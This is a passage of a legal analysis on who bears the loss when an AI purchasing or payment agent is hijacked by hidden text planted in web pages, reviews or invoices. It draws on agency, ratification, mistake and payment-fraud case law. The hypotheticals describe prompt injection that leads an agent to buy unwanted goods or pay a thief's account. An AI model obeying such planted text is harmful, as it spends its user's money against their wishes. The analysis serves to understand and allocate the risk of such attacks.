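A merchant that has reason to doubt an agent's authority may have to check it before relying on it. Two English cases about stolen money show what can count as a reason. Sir Harold Reckitt gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques for him, and Terrington used one to pay for his own Rolls-Royce. The car dealers could see that an agent was paying his own debt with his principal's money, but they accepted the cheque without asking. Sir Harold recovered the money from them. He also won against the bank that had collected other cheques for Terrington.

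*Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, which discusses both cases, states the test broadly. A third party cannot rely on apparent authority if it failed to check the agent's authority when a reasonable person in its position would have done so. *Tacking fraud* (Bergson, 2026) argues that the third party need only check if it knows something that calls for an explanation, although the test, read literally, might require some checking of every order. The English Court of Appeal took the same view as Bergson in *Giwa v JNFX* (2025), holding that the duty to inquire applies only if the third party has reason to believe that the agent lacks authority.

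On that view, the merchant in the shopping case did not have to ask the consumer about a normal-looking order. The merchant would have had to ask if the order had come with a message that repeated part of the planted text, or if an account that had only bought coffee filters before had ordered forty machines for delivery to a stranger.

Even fairly obvious oddities may not be enough. In the Court of Appeal's recent case *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors* (2026), fraudsters set up a company in a stolen name and opened accounts for it with Moorwand, a payment firm. A Moorwand employee wrote that a utility bill supplied with the application "looks fake", but there was no evidence that anyone followed this up. A couple later paid £160,000 into the account as a supposed investment. Most of it was gone within ten days, including some spent on bitcoin and a payment to a luxury watch dealer.

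The trial judge found that nothing had put Moorwand on inquiry about whether the company had authorised the payments. A second judge disagreed and ordered Moorwand to put the money back. 3VB's *Court of Appeal restores first instance decision in APP fraud appeal* reports that the Court of Appeal then reinstated the trial judge's decision because his assessment was one he was entitled to make. Since two judges reached opposite conclusions from the same warning signs, merchants and consumers should expect similar uncertainty.

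Automation makes it harder to say what a merchant knew, because an online shop's fraud filter may mark an order as risky without any employee reading the result. Bergson quotes a judgment by Lord Sumption under which people have notice of what they would know if they reasonably appreciated the meaning of information they already have. A high fraud score could well be such information. The factors English judges consider for banks also include the amount, any unusual features and the available means of inquiry. Courts may come to expect merchants to send an automatic message asking the account holder to confirm an unusual order, since doing so costs almost nothing.

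But a test based on what the merchant knows can reward ignorance, the same weakness the *Hydrolevel* majority saw in a ratification rule. A shop that keeps no order history and runs no fraud filter will seldom have reason to doubt an order.

### Could the consumer plead mistake?

If the agent had apparent authority, the consumer could still try to cancel the contract for mistake. The main US rule is section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. It requires that the party seeking to cancel was mistaken about a basic assumption behind the contract, that the mistake makes the exchange materially worse for that party, and that the party did not bear the risk of the mistake. It also requires either that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it through its own fault.

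This does not help the kettle buyer much against an honest merchant. The buyer assumed the agent would buy a kettle, but the machine it bought was worth the $900 price, and the merchant had no reason to know anything was wrong. A court could also decide that people who let software shop unsupervised take the risk of its errors. Section 164 of the same Restatement, which covers lies told by outsiders, also protects a party that dealt in good faith, had no reason to know of the lie, and has given value or materially relied on the deal.

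The best-known decision on mistakes in contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020), which concerned trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. A failure in Quoine's systems left very few orders on the exchange and triggered forced purchases of the currency ether for some customers. The purchases went through at the best price available, about 10 bitcoin per ether, which was roughly 250 times the market rate. The seller was a company called B2C2, whose trading software had offered that price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued and won.

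The majority held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. The programs had set the price exactly as their designers intended. The kettle buyer's mistake was also about how a system would behave, so this reasoning favours the merchant. In an example very close to the shopping case, the court said that a contract stands if a buyer accepts a bad price because someone told them a falsehood, and the seller neither knew of the falsehood nor took part in it.

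The court also had to decide whose knowledge counts when nobody on either side knows that a contract is being made. It chose the programmer's, including anything he learned before the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept those prices, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. It accepted that B2C2's programmer had set the extreme prices mainly to protect the company if something unexpected happened, so he had neither the knowledge nor the aim. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

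An ordinary online checkout is similar to B2C2's software, so a court could ask what the people who built and ran it knew. A shop that had designed its pages to exploit shopping agents would fail this test. But the test relies on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the problem of AI systems that are not deterministic and act without human involvement. The problem would be most serious if the merchant also sold through an AI agent. The agent's developers might have had no view about the sale, and there might be nobody else whose knowledge a court could examine.

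### Who can enforce the espresso sale?

An attacker who planted the text cannot enforce the sale, because he knows the consumer didn't ask for an espresso machine and so has no reasonable belief for the law to protect. The same applies to a shopkeeper who hides instructions in his own listings to make agents buy more expensive goods.

An accomplice who knew about the planted text is in the same position. The case is harder when a merchant pays marketers a commission and does not know that one of them is planting text to earn it. Under the rule in *Lloyd*, if the marketer was the merchant's agent and planted the text while promoting its goods, the merchant may have to answer for the fraud even though the marketer only wanted the commission. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations made by agent* describes *Giwa*, where the same principle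 made a payment company liable for its agent's lies. If the marketer was an independent business, the consumer would probably have to prove that the merchant knew about the planted text or had reason to suspect it.

An honest merchant has a good claim if the consumer had an account with it and the order looked normal. The consumer would then owe the $900 and have to rely on the merchant's returns policy or seek the money from someone else. This is harsh on the consumer, but neither of them did anything unusual, and only the consumer knew about the limit. The result is less certain with a guest checkout, because the merchant has much weaker evidence of a manifestation.

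The merchant's position is also weaker if the planted text was on its own website, perhaps in a customer review. The consumer can argue under section 153 that the merchant caused the mistake by failing to check its pages. It is also harder for the merchant to claim that it had no part in the deception, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website. Still, hosting the text does not make the merchant dishonest, and if it knew nothing about the text, it may have reasonably believed that the consumer wanted the machine. Letting the consumer return the machine at the merchant's expense would be sensible, since the merchant could have screened its reviews. But no court has yet decided how much screening is reasonable, and text that misleads an AI agent may look harmless to a moderator.

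A merchant that saw real warning signs and shipped the machine anyway should lose. On the reasoning in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, a bank that ignores such signs cannot charge an unauthorised payment to its customer's account, and the customer need not prove that asking questions would have exposed the fraud. If courts treated merchants the same way, a merchant could not argue in its defence that the consumer might not have answered the phone.

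### The $1 sale and the second buyer

Under agency law, as under the UNCITRAL model law, the customer who planted the text cannot enforce the $1 sale. The seller can refuse to deliver, or demand the goods back if it has already shipped them.

The right outcome is less clear when a customer openly talks a sales agent into a bad deal. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, discusses a social media post about a small UK business whose chatbot offered an 80% discount after a customer spent an hour persuading it. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. Hinojosa argues that businesses should honour their chatbots' promises, because customers cannot tell which ones the business has authorised.

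That is convincing for a customer who simply asks about a fare, as Moffatt did, but less so on the facts of the post. The ordering system rejected the discount code, and the customer then paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. Somebody who has pressed a chatbot for an hour and then seen its code fail has good reason to doubt that the business agreed to the discount.

The seller's biggest problem arises when the crook has resold the goods to an innocent person. In US law, whether that person can keep them depends mainly on section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted. A thief who takes goods from a warehouse cannot pass ownership to anyone. But if the owner delivers the goods under a purchase, the buyer can pass good title to someone who pays for them in good faith, even if the buyer used criminal fraud to get them.

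The seller could argue that planted text, rather than the seller, caused the delivery, so the crook had no more right to the goods than a thief would. That argument would be hard to make if the seller had set up its warehouse to ship whatever the agent sold. The second buyer would therefore probably keep the goods, leaving the seller with a claim against the crook. But a second buyer who paid a suspiciously low price might not count as acting in good faith.

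The result could be the opposite in Singapore or England. The Singapore Court of Appeal explains that the common law treats a contract as void if one party knows that the other is mistaken about a term, such as the price. The crook generally doesn't get ownership of the goods under a void sale and so can't pass it on, which means the second buyer would have to return the goods or pay the seller for them. But if a court treated the case as an ordinary fraud, the sale would be valid until the seller cancelled it, and a second buyer who paid in good faith before then would keep the goods.

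## When does the principal become bound by what it does afterwards?

If the agent had no apparent authority, the $900 order does not bind the kettle buyer when the agent places it, but the buyer can become bound later by ratifying it. A person ratifies an unauthorised deal by learning of it and accepting it, and the law then treats the deal as authorised from the start. A buyer who knows how the espresso machine came to be ordered and uses it every morning may owe the $900 for that reason alone.

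### What ratification requires

Sections 4.01 to 4.08 of the Restatement contain the US rules on ratification. Under section 4.01, a person ratifies an act by assenting to it, or by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of assent. The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019) repeats an example from the Restatement's commentary. A car dealer's salesperson, who isn't authorized to speak publicly for the business, defames a competitor on television, and the dealer congratulates him on his appearance. The dealer has ratified the defamation without mentioning consent. A principal can also ratify a deal by keeping its benefits.

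Under section 4.06, a person who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts is not bound by the ratification, unless they knew they lacked those facts.

The other sections mostly protect the third party. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see whether the deal turns out well before accepting it. DeMott explains that section 4.05 limits this advantage, because ratification comes too late if the merchant has already withdrawn or if events have made it unfair to hold the merchant to the sale. English law gives the merchant no such right to withdraw. Section 4.07 rules out partial ratification, so the buyer cannot keep the machine and pay only $100. Section 4.04 requires legal capacity at the time of ratification.

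Section 4.08 covers a principal who only appears to have ratified. Suppose the merchant emails to ask whether the order is correct, and the buyer replies "yes, fine" without looking. If the merchant ships the machine because of that reply, a court may stop the buyer from denying the ratification.

Accepting money from someone else is not necessarily ratification. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The opposing insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by accepting this payment, but the court held that this was not clear without more facts. A kettle buyer who accepts a goodwill payment from the agent's provider could likewise argue that doing so did not ratify what the agent did.

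Section 4.03 is hard to apply to software because it requires that the actor was an agent or purported to be one. Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit called AI "a tool, not a person" in Amazon's case against Perplexity. That ruling concerned access to Amazon's computers, but if courts strictly treated AI as a tool, ratification would rarely apply, because the order would be either the buyer's own act, which needs no ratification, or the attacker's.

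### Can anyone ratify a forgery?

Courts have faced a similar difficulty with forged signatures. In the English case *Brook v Hook*, someone forged a man's name on a promissory note, and the man later signed a paper accepting responsibility for it. The court held that he could not ratify the forgery, because a forger does not claim to be anyone's agent. The Irish Statute Book's *Bills of Exchange Act, 1882* likewise preserves ratification only for an unauthorised signature "not amounting to a forgery".

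This objection applies to an AI agent that logs in as the buyer and never reveals that it is software. English law also prevents a principal from ratifying if the third party did not know that an agent was involved, but the Restatement allows it.

Unlike *Brook v Hook*, US law on cheques and promissory notes allows a person to ratify a forged signature. The standard text, published by the Nebraska Legislature as *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-403*, allows ratification of an unauthorised signature, and the official comment, reproduced by the D.C. Council, includes forgeries. The comment says that the rules of agency apply "although the forger is not an agent", and that keeping the benefits with knowledge of the forgery can be enough. US courts had once disagreed about whether a forgery could be ratified, as the Indiana Supreme Court noted in *Henry v. Heeb* in 1888. Section 3-403 does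 not govern an online order, but if a person can ratify a criminal's forgery, it would be odd if they could not ratify a purchase by software they chose themselves.

English law can still hold a silent principal responsible through estoppel. In *Greenwood v. Martins Bank*, decided in the early 1930s, a wife had forged her husband's signature on 44 cheques worth £410. He found out in October 1929 but said nothing to the bank for eight months, and she died just as he decided to report it. Her death ended the bank's right to sue over the forgeries. The Court of Appeal held that he had not ratified or adopted the cheques, but that he could not deny the signatures because he had a duty to tell the bank and his silence had deprived it of a claim. He bore the whole £410 loss, no matter how little the bank's claim had been worth.

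A merchant could rely on *Greenwood* if the buyer stayed silent while the merchant lost its chance to recover the money from the attacker. The merchant would first have to show that the buyer had a duty to speak, which is harder for a shop with a one-time customer than for a bank.

In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972), the Supreme Court of California reached a similar result through ratification. Joyce Rakestraw's husband signed her name to a $75,000 note, secured on her property, to finance a supermarket. She learned of the forgeries within days and consulted a lawyer but did not report them. She claimed to own the supermarket, asked for shares in the company that ran it and went there every day. She challenged the forgeries only three years later, when the business and the marriage had failed and the lender's side had sued her.

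The court held that she had ratified the loan. She argued that she had no real choice because the money was already spent, but the court replied that she could have told the lender she disowned the note, even if she could not repay it. So in the invoice case, the company should report the payment even though the $48,000 is gone.

Rakestraw also lost a $30,000 verdict against Rodrigues, a friend of her husband's who had helped get the forged document notarised, because she had ratified the transaction. A principal that accepts a purchase made by its hijacked agent may likewise lose claims against others involved. But the court said accepting a deal only to limit a loss is not ratification.

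### Which facts are material after a hijack?

The kettle buyer may know about the purchase long before learning that planted text caused it. If the purchase is the only material fact, the buyer can ratify as soon as they know what the agent bought and at what price. If the planted text is material too, the buyer might use the machine for months and still be free to reject the sale.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984) supports the narrower reading. It requires knowledge of the obligation and acceptance of its benefit, and does not mention why the agent acted. This reading is also practical, because the buyer can decide whether they want a $900 espresso machine without knowing why the agent chose it. Many victims will never find out what their agent read, so a test that required this knowledge would seldom allow ratification.

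Other authorities use broader language. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". In *Gleason v. Henry* (1873), an Illinois court held that recognising a forged note and promising to pay it was not enough to ratify it without full knowledge of the facts. *Section 2314* of the California Civil Code lets a person rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* suggests an exception for third parties who have relied on the ratification in good faith, which would protect a merchant that had turned down another buyer for its last machine.

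It would be sensible to treat the planted text as material if it changes what the buyer is agreeing to or gives the buyer a claim against the merchant. Text that an outsider planted on an unrelated website usually does neither if the merchant is honest. If the text was in the merchant's own listing, it should count as material, because a buyer who knew about it might well have sent the machine back and demanded a refund.

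In the invoice case, the deception is plainly material. A manager who sees the $48,000 payment in the accounts and approves it, believing it went to the supplier, has not agreed to pay a thief.

### From order to discovery

Suppose the agent orders the espresso machine on March 2. The buyer overlooks the receipt, assumes the machine is a present from a sister, and starts using it. The table covers only ratification, because if the agent had apparent authority, the order would have bound the buyer from March 2.

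| Date and event | Has the buyer ratified? | What would a prompt repudiation and return change? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2: the agent places the order | No. The buyer has done nothing yet. | Cancelling would probably stop the shipment, at almost no cost. |
| March 2: the receipt arrives by email | No. Even a buyer who read it would not ratify by staying silent for a few hours. | A quick reply could still stop the shipment. |
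| March 5: the machine arrives | No. The buyer thinks it is a present. | The merchant would get an unopened machine back and lose little more than postage. |
| March 7: the buyer starts using it | No, but a buyer who had read the receipt probably would have. | The merchant would get a used machine back and might claim for the lost value. |
| March 30: the buyer reads the card statement | Not immediately. Continuing to use the machine probably ratifies the sale. | The earlier use would not count as ratification. |
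| April 9: the buyer learns of the planted text | Yes, if they continue to use it. If they already did so after March 30, the answer depends on whether the text was material. | If the text was material, the buyer could still reject the sale. |

The Arkansas Supreme Court's 1897 decision in *Martin v. Hickman* supports the answer for March 7. A principal received property that his agent had bought without authority, and he sold it before learning that the agent had exceeded its powers. He had not ratified the purchase, because he could no longer return the property when he found out. The kettle buyer can still return the machine on March 30, so keeping it from then on is a choice. Payment law sets its own deadlines for checking a statement.

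Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that a customer who could have corrected an agent's error before the purchase became final, and chose not to, has arguably adopted the transaction. That is reasonable if the customer saw a confirmation screen, but not if the hijacked agent clicked through it, because then the customer made no choice.

The same rules apply to a company. Suppose a hijacked purchasing agent orders $20,000 of parts, and the factory uses half of them before a manager discovers that nobody wanted the order. Using those parts did not ratify the purchase, though the supplier could probably claim their reasonable value. If the manager then lets the factory use the rest, the company has probably ratified the whole order, including any parts it would rather have returned. The company could avoid this by telling the supplier at once and setting the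 remaining parts aside.

### When nobody reads the logs

A company's agent may make thousands of purchases a month without any employee looking at them individually. Venable warns that an AI agent's unauthorised acts may bind a company that leaves them unchallenged. The UNC School of Government's *Agency*, a North Carolina jury instruction, also allows ratification by silence, but only by someone who knows all the material facts.

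Even when the principal knows what the agent did, its silence counts as ratification only in some circumstances. In *Panamerican Operating v. Maud Smith Estate*, a Texas court quoted the Restatement's commentary, under which silence counts when a reasonable person would object to what others will infer from it. DeMott gives the example of a principal who has led the third party, through past dealings, to treat a lack of objection as approval. A supplier that has filled 300 orders from the same agent without a complaint could argue that its customer has done the same.

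The company would answer that it could not object to an order it never saw. The supplier's best reply is that the company knew it wasn't checking its orders. In *Henderson*, the Ninth Circuit held that a principal can ratify through "willful ignorance" if it knows facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and goes ahead without investigating. A company that pays a monthly bill for 5,000 purchases without opening it has arguably chosen to accept whatever is on it. But DeMott says that open-ended consent is not enough, because the principal has to accept a particular act. Paying an unread bill for ten times the usual amount should therefore be stronger evidence of ratification than paying an ordinary unread bill that includes a hijacked order.

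### Does the company know what its agent has read?

The supplier may try to avoid this problem by arguing that the agent's knowledge counts as the company's. Section 5.03 of the Restatement imputes to a principal what its agent knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the agent's duties. A company is therefore normally treated as knowing what its purchasing manager knows. If the rule covered AI agents, the company would be treated as knowing about the planted text as soon as the agent read it.

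The drafters wrote section 5.03 for agents who are persons and can pass on what they learn. Text in an AI agent's log is more like an unopened letter than something such a person knows. Section 5.04 makes an exception to imputation for an agent that acts against the principal, intending to serve only itself or someone else. A hijacked agent serves a stranger, but it is hard to say that it intends anything. The exception also does not apply where imputation is necessary to protect a third party who dealt in good faith, so an honest supplier might still be able to rely on imputation.

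The company's strongest argument is that requiring a principal to know the material facts before it can ratify an act would offer little protection if the agent's knowledge counted as the principal's. An agent that exceeds its authority will often know that it has done so. Courts should therefore look for a human who knew. If the agent alerted a manager to a strange order and the manager read the alert, the company has that knowledge through the manager.

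Digital records can make knowledge easier to prove. The notes to the North Carolina instruction cite *IO Moonwalkers v. Banc of America Merchant Services*, in which a court found that a company had ratified a contract whose documents it had received and reviewed. But a record that someone opened a document proves less if the company's AI agent may have opened it.

Suppose a second AI agent, which checks a company's deliveries, matches the unwanted parts to the hijacked agent's order and tells the supplier that everything is correct. A human clerk whose job included approving deliveries might have ratified the purchase by doing the same. But the second agent only compared two records, and no person decided to accept the parts. The second agent is also not the first agent's subagent, because section 3.15 of the Restatement defines a subagent as a person.

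The supplier would have a stronger argument in estoppel under section 4.08. A message from the company's own system confirmed to the supplier that the order was correct, and the supplier may have turned away another customer because of it. Under the comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic agent's acts are treated as its user's, so a court could well regard the message as the company's.

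### Is it safer not to look?

As the *Hydrolevel* majority recognised, a rule based on ratification gives a principal some reason not to find out what its agent has done. *Henderson* shows both this problem and the limits of staying ignorant. USA Funds owned student loans and hired Navient to service them, and Navient hired debt collectors. A borrower alleged that the collectors had made illegal automated calls to a number she had not provided. USA Funds' audits had found improper calls by collectors, but it kept accepting the loan payments the collectors brought in.

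The majority held that a jury could find ratification, either because USA Funds knew about the illegal calls or because it had chosen not to investigate. The audits were important evidence against it, which might discourage other companies from conducting them. But the majority also counted the lack of monitoring against USA Funds and suggested that it had arranged its business to remain ignorant. Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification* concludes that companies would need much stronger oversight of their contractors to avoid liability.

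Judge Bybee dissented, pointing out that USA Funds had reported problems to Navient and asked it to correct them. He thought the majority was close to imposing strict liability on anyone who knew that violations occurred in the industry. His objection would be serious for AI agents, because every deployer can read that prompt injection cannot be entirely prevented. That general knowledge should not be enough to ratify a particular purchase, but an alert that the company's own agent has started buying from an unknown supplier could be.

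The majority contrasted USA Funds with the manufacturers in *Hodgin v. UTC*, which investigated complaints about their retailers' calls and ended their agreements with the offenders. A deployer that checks its agent's purchases and promptly rejects the bad ones is similarly hard to accuse of ratification. One that ignores the alerts it collects creates evidence against itself. A deployer that collects no alerts may escape ratification, but it can still be liable under apparent authority and will probably discover a bad purchase too late to cancel the order or return the goods.

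## How have courts divided losses from hacked email and forged payment orders?

In the invoice case, a thief has the company's $48,000 and the supplier still wants to be paid. No court appears to have ruled on an AI agent that paid a doctored invoice, but many people have been tricked into paying one. Typically an intruder poses as a supplier or a lawyer and emails false bank details, which the victim uses to send the money. The FBI calls this business email compromise.

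The victim may then face two disputes. The intended payee can still demand payment, and the victim can ask its bank for a refund. Carelessness matters a great deal in disputes between payer and payee but much less in disputes with banks.

### Who pays when the money goes to an impostor?

Arrow Truck Sales agreed to buy twelve trucks from Top Quality Truck & Equipment for $570,000. Arrow's manager and Top Quality's salesman had done business before, and the salesman emailed the same wiring instructions as in the past. But fraudsters had broken into both men's email. They used the salesman's account to send "updated" instructions with an out-of-state bank and a different beneficiary, and Arrow wired them the money. Top Quality never received it and refused to deliver the trucks.

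Arrow sued in a federal court in Florida and lost in 2015. According to Judge Siler, who discussed the case in *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), the trial judge found that neither Arrow's manager nor the salesman had been negligent with his email account. But the manager had conflicting instructions and didn't call the salesman to ask which were right. The manager had the better chance of discovering the fraud, so Arrow bore the loss.

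In *Bile v. RREMC, LLC* (E.D. Va. 2016), the intended recipient bore the loss instead. Amangoua Bile had settled a discrimination claim for $65,000. His lawyer received an email, supposedly from Bile, asking for the money to go to a Barclays account in London. The sender's address ended in aoi.com rather than aol.com. The lawyer phoned Bile and learned that the email was fake, then deleted it without warning the other side.

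Two days later, the lawyers agreed by phone that the defendants would pay by cheque. That evening the defendants' lawyer received an email from the real account of Bile's lawyer, asking for a wire transfer to the same Barclays account. The email used his usual form of address and had the typing errors the judge found characteristic of his emails. The defendants' law firm wired $63,000 and could not get it back.

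The judge held that the firm had taken ordinary care, though it might have been more careful about a request to send money overseas. The judge found that Bile's lawyer had not taken ordinary care, because he failed to give a warning that would have stopped the transfer. Bile had to drop his lawsuit without receiving the $63,000.

The *Beau Townsend* case involved a larger sum and more evidence against both sides. A hacker got into the sales manager's email account at Beau Townsend Ford, an Ohio dealership, and set up rules that diverted a buyer's messages, so that the hacker could read them and decide which ones the manager saw. The buyer, Don Hinds Ford, wanted to pay for twenty Ford Explorers by cheque. Writing from the manager's address, the hacker asked for a wire transfer instead, citing "some tax related procedures". Don Hinds sent $736,225 to a Texas account in the name of a logistics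 company, and collected the cars. The two companies discovered the fraud when the manager called to ask about the cheque.

The trial judge ordered Don Hinds to pay again only because Beau Townsend had received nothing. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed and called for a trial on how much each dealership was at fault, since Beau Townsend had let a hacker into its email and Don Hinds had not checked a strange request. Another dealer, which had agreed to buy six Explorers for about $220,000, also received false wiring instructions, but it became suspicious and discovered the fraud by contacting Beau Townsend. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, and it did not decide who would finally bear the loss.

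A more recent case, *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Development Corp.* (2025), is firmer authority because a California appeals court decided it after the trial judge had weighed the evidence. The defendants had agreed to pay Thomas $475,000 to settle an injury claim but sent the money to someone posing as his lawyer. The court made them pay again. Wernick (2025) notes in *Risk Allocation in Fraudulent Funds Transfers to Cybercriminals* that the question was new in California and that the federal cases the court cited had all put the loss on the party best placed to prevent the fraud.

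The defendants had several chances to prevent the loss. Proskauer's *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer* (2025) reports that the settlement called for a cheque to the lawyer's trust account and that the request for a wire transfer came a week later. WSHB's *Misrouted Money, Real Consequences* adds that the defence lawyer called the phone number in the email, got a failure message and went ahead anyway. The court found no fault on Thomas's side.

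Other payers have lost for similar reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding Cyber Imposter Fraud and Liability Risks* describes one that still owed $240,000 under a settlement because it could have called the other side's lawyer to confirm the new bank details. The payer is usually the one who sees those details, and checking them by phone takes little effort. The main exception is when a payee knows about the danger and keeps quiet, as Bile's lawyer did.

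It is less clear whether a payee should bear the loss just because a hacker got into its email. The judge in *Arrow* did not treat the hack as proof of negligence, while the Sixth Circuit thought poor email security could make Beau Townsend responsible. FinTech Weekly's *Business Email Compromise Fraud* reports that courts have disagreed, even on similar facts, about which side could best have prevented the fraud.

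### Borrowing the rules for cheques

Judges had little law on false emails, so they borrowed from Article 3 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers cheques and promissory notes. Article 3 does not govern wire transfers or settlement agreements, but the *Bile* court found it persuasive because it deals with impostors and forged signatures.

Article 3 starts from the position that a debt survives if the cheque never reaches the creditor. Three sections then deal with fraud:

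- Section 3-404 covers impostors. If someone poses as the payee and persuades a company to issue a cheque, anyone can effectively sign the back of it in the payee's name. A bank that pays the cheque in good faith can therefore usually leave the loss with the company. If the bank's own lack of ordinary care substantially contributed to the loss, it has to bear a corresponding share.
- Section 3-405 covers employees. An employer that gives an employee responsibility for cheques usually bears the loss if that employee forges a payee's signature on the back of one. The official comment justifies this by the employer's ability to choose and supervise its staff. The employer can recover a share from a bank that was also careless.
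- Section 3-406 covers carelessness more generally. A person whose lack of ordinary care substantially contributes to a forged signature cannot use the forgery as an objection against someone who paid in good faith. If both were careless, they share the loss in proportion.

One official example under section 3-406 resembles the stolen signature stamp in agency law. An employer keeps a rubber stamp of its signature in an unlocked drawer with its blank cheques, and somebody uses them to steal money. A court could find that the employer was careless and must bear the loss. A bank or supplier might make a similar argument against a company that gives an AI agent access to its bank account and lets it pay anyone.

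Section 3-405 fits less closely, because an AI agent is not an employee and a hijacked one does not forge a signature. But the reason for the rule applies fairly well, since the company chose the agent and decided how closely to supervise it.

Under these rules, who bears the loss depends on whether each party took ordinary care, which for a business means following the reasonable commercial standards of its trade and area. Courts often summarise the rules less exactly, by saying that the party best placed to prevent the fraud should lose. The law firm in *Bile* could have prevented the loss with one phone call, but it won because it had taken ordinary care and Bile's lawyer had not. Sections 3-404 and 3-406 also allow a court to split the loss, whereas that summary suggests that one party must bear it all.

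The trial judge's simpler approach in *Beau Townsend* has some merit. The seller had handed over twenty cars and received nothing, and a rule that the buyer still owes the price is easy to apply. Comparing the two sides' carelessness requires evidence about email settings, office routines and phone calls. For a $48,000 invoice, a trial on those questions could cost more than the debt. Still, it seems unfair to ignore fault completely when the false instructions came from the seller's own email account.

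### Does the company still owe its supplier?

In the invoice case, the company almost certainly starts out owing the supplier $48,000. It agreed to pay for the goods, and paying a thief does not discharge the debt. The company can reduce what it owes only by showing that the supplier was at fault.

Suppose the thief sent the doctored invoice from an address that differed from the supplier's by one letter. The supplier did nothing wrong and may not have known about the invoice. The company has to pay again, so the goods cost it $96,000 in total.

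The company has a better argument if the thief sent the invoice from the supplier's real email account, especially if the supplier knew about the intruder and failed to warn its customers. If a court found the supplier 25% responsible, the company would owe another $36,000 and the supplier would bear the remaining $12,000.

The company could also argue estoppel against a careless supplier. The Sixth Circuit relied for this on *Luken v. Buckeye Parking Corporation* (1945), in which a Cincinnati company closed its parking lot for a day and blocked the entrance with a log. A seventeen-year-old posed as the attendant, took a regular customer's keys and crashed her car. The court held that the parking company could be liable if its carelessness had let him look like its attendant and the customer had been reasonably careful. Similarly, a supplier with poor email security has arguably let a hacker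 pose as the supplier. But as Siler acknowledges, some later Ohio decisions require more than carelessness, so the company could not count on this argument.

Prompt injection makes a third version possible. Suppose the invoice shows the supplier's real bank details, but hidden text tells the agent to pay a different account. A human clerk would have paid the supplier. Even if the thief added the text by hacking the supplier's email, the supplier could argue that the money was lost only because the company let an AI agent read the invoice. The company could respond that the supplier's email account was hacked, but a court would have good reason to put most of the loss on the company.

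In each version, a court would probably look at how the company had set up its payments, and might ask whether a change of bank details required someone to call the supplier on a number already on file. The lawyer in *Thomas* instead used the number in the impostor's email, and an agent that checks a doctored invoice by replying to the sender has the same problem. If similar businesses normally confirm new bank details by phone, a company that skipped the call because its agent was faster would struggle to show ordinary care.

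### When does a bank have to refund a business?

A company that has paid its supplier twice will want a refund from its bank. Article 4A of the UCC governs wire transfers and many other electronic payments by businesses. Consumer payments mostly fall under separate federal rules.

Under section 4A-202(a), a payment order is authorised if the customer authorised it or is otherwise bound by it under agency law. The customer then has to pay, regardless of how good the bank's security was.

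Section 4A-202(b) protects the bank even if the order was unauthorised, but only if the bank and customer had agreed to verify orders through a commercially reasonable security procedure (Dorsey, 2012). The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written limits the customer had placed on payments. To decide whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, courts consider the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the other procedures the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use.

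Section 4A-203 also lets the customer avoid paying for an unauthorised order that passed the security procedure if it proves that the breach did not come from its own side. The customer must show that the person who caused the order was not someone it had entrusted with payments or the security procedure, and that this person had neither gained access to its payment systems nor obtained the information needed for the breach from a source it controlled. This may help if a criminal stole the information from the bank.

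If the bank cannot enforce the order under these rules, section 4A-204 requires it to refund the money with interest. A customer that carelessly fails to report the problem within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment, can lose the interest but not the refund. However, under section 4A-505, a customer that does not object within a year of that notice can no longer do so.

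### Valid passwords and unread warnings

The leading case on unreasonable security is *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), decided by the First Circuit, another federal appeals court. In May 2009, thieves made six withdrawals totalling $588,851.26 from a construction company's account. Chief Judge Lynch (2012) noted that they had correctly answered the company's security questions. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving about $345,000 missing.

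Proskauer's *Door to Increased Liability for Banks Opened by U.S. Court of Appeals* reports that the bank's system had flagged every withdrawal as high risk, but the bank let them through without alerting the customer. The bank had also set the system to ask the security questions for nearly every payment, which gave any malware that recorded keystrokes more chances to capture the answers.

The First Circuit held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. It reversed the judgment for the bank and sent the case back to the trial court to consider what duties Article 4A placed on Patco. Proskauer says this was the first time a federal appeals court had rejected a bank's claim that its security procedure was commercially reasonable.

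In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), by contrast, the Eighth Circuit held that the customer, Choice, had to bear the loss. A thief used malware to get an employee's login details and imitate the employee's computer, then wired $440,000 from Choice's account to Cyprus. The bank had offered dual control, under which a second employee has to approve each transfer, but Choice had declined it in writing. The court held that the bank's procedure was reasonable.

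A correct password therefore doesn't always protect the bank. But in both cases outsiders had stolen the customer's login details, so the payments were plainly not authorised. A company that gives its own AI agent a login is in a weaker position than those customers.

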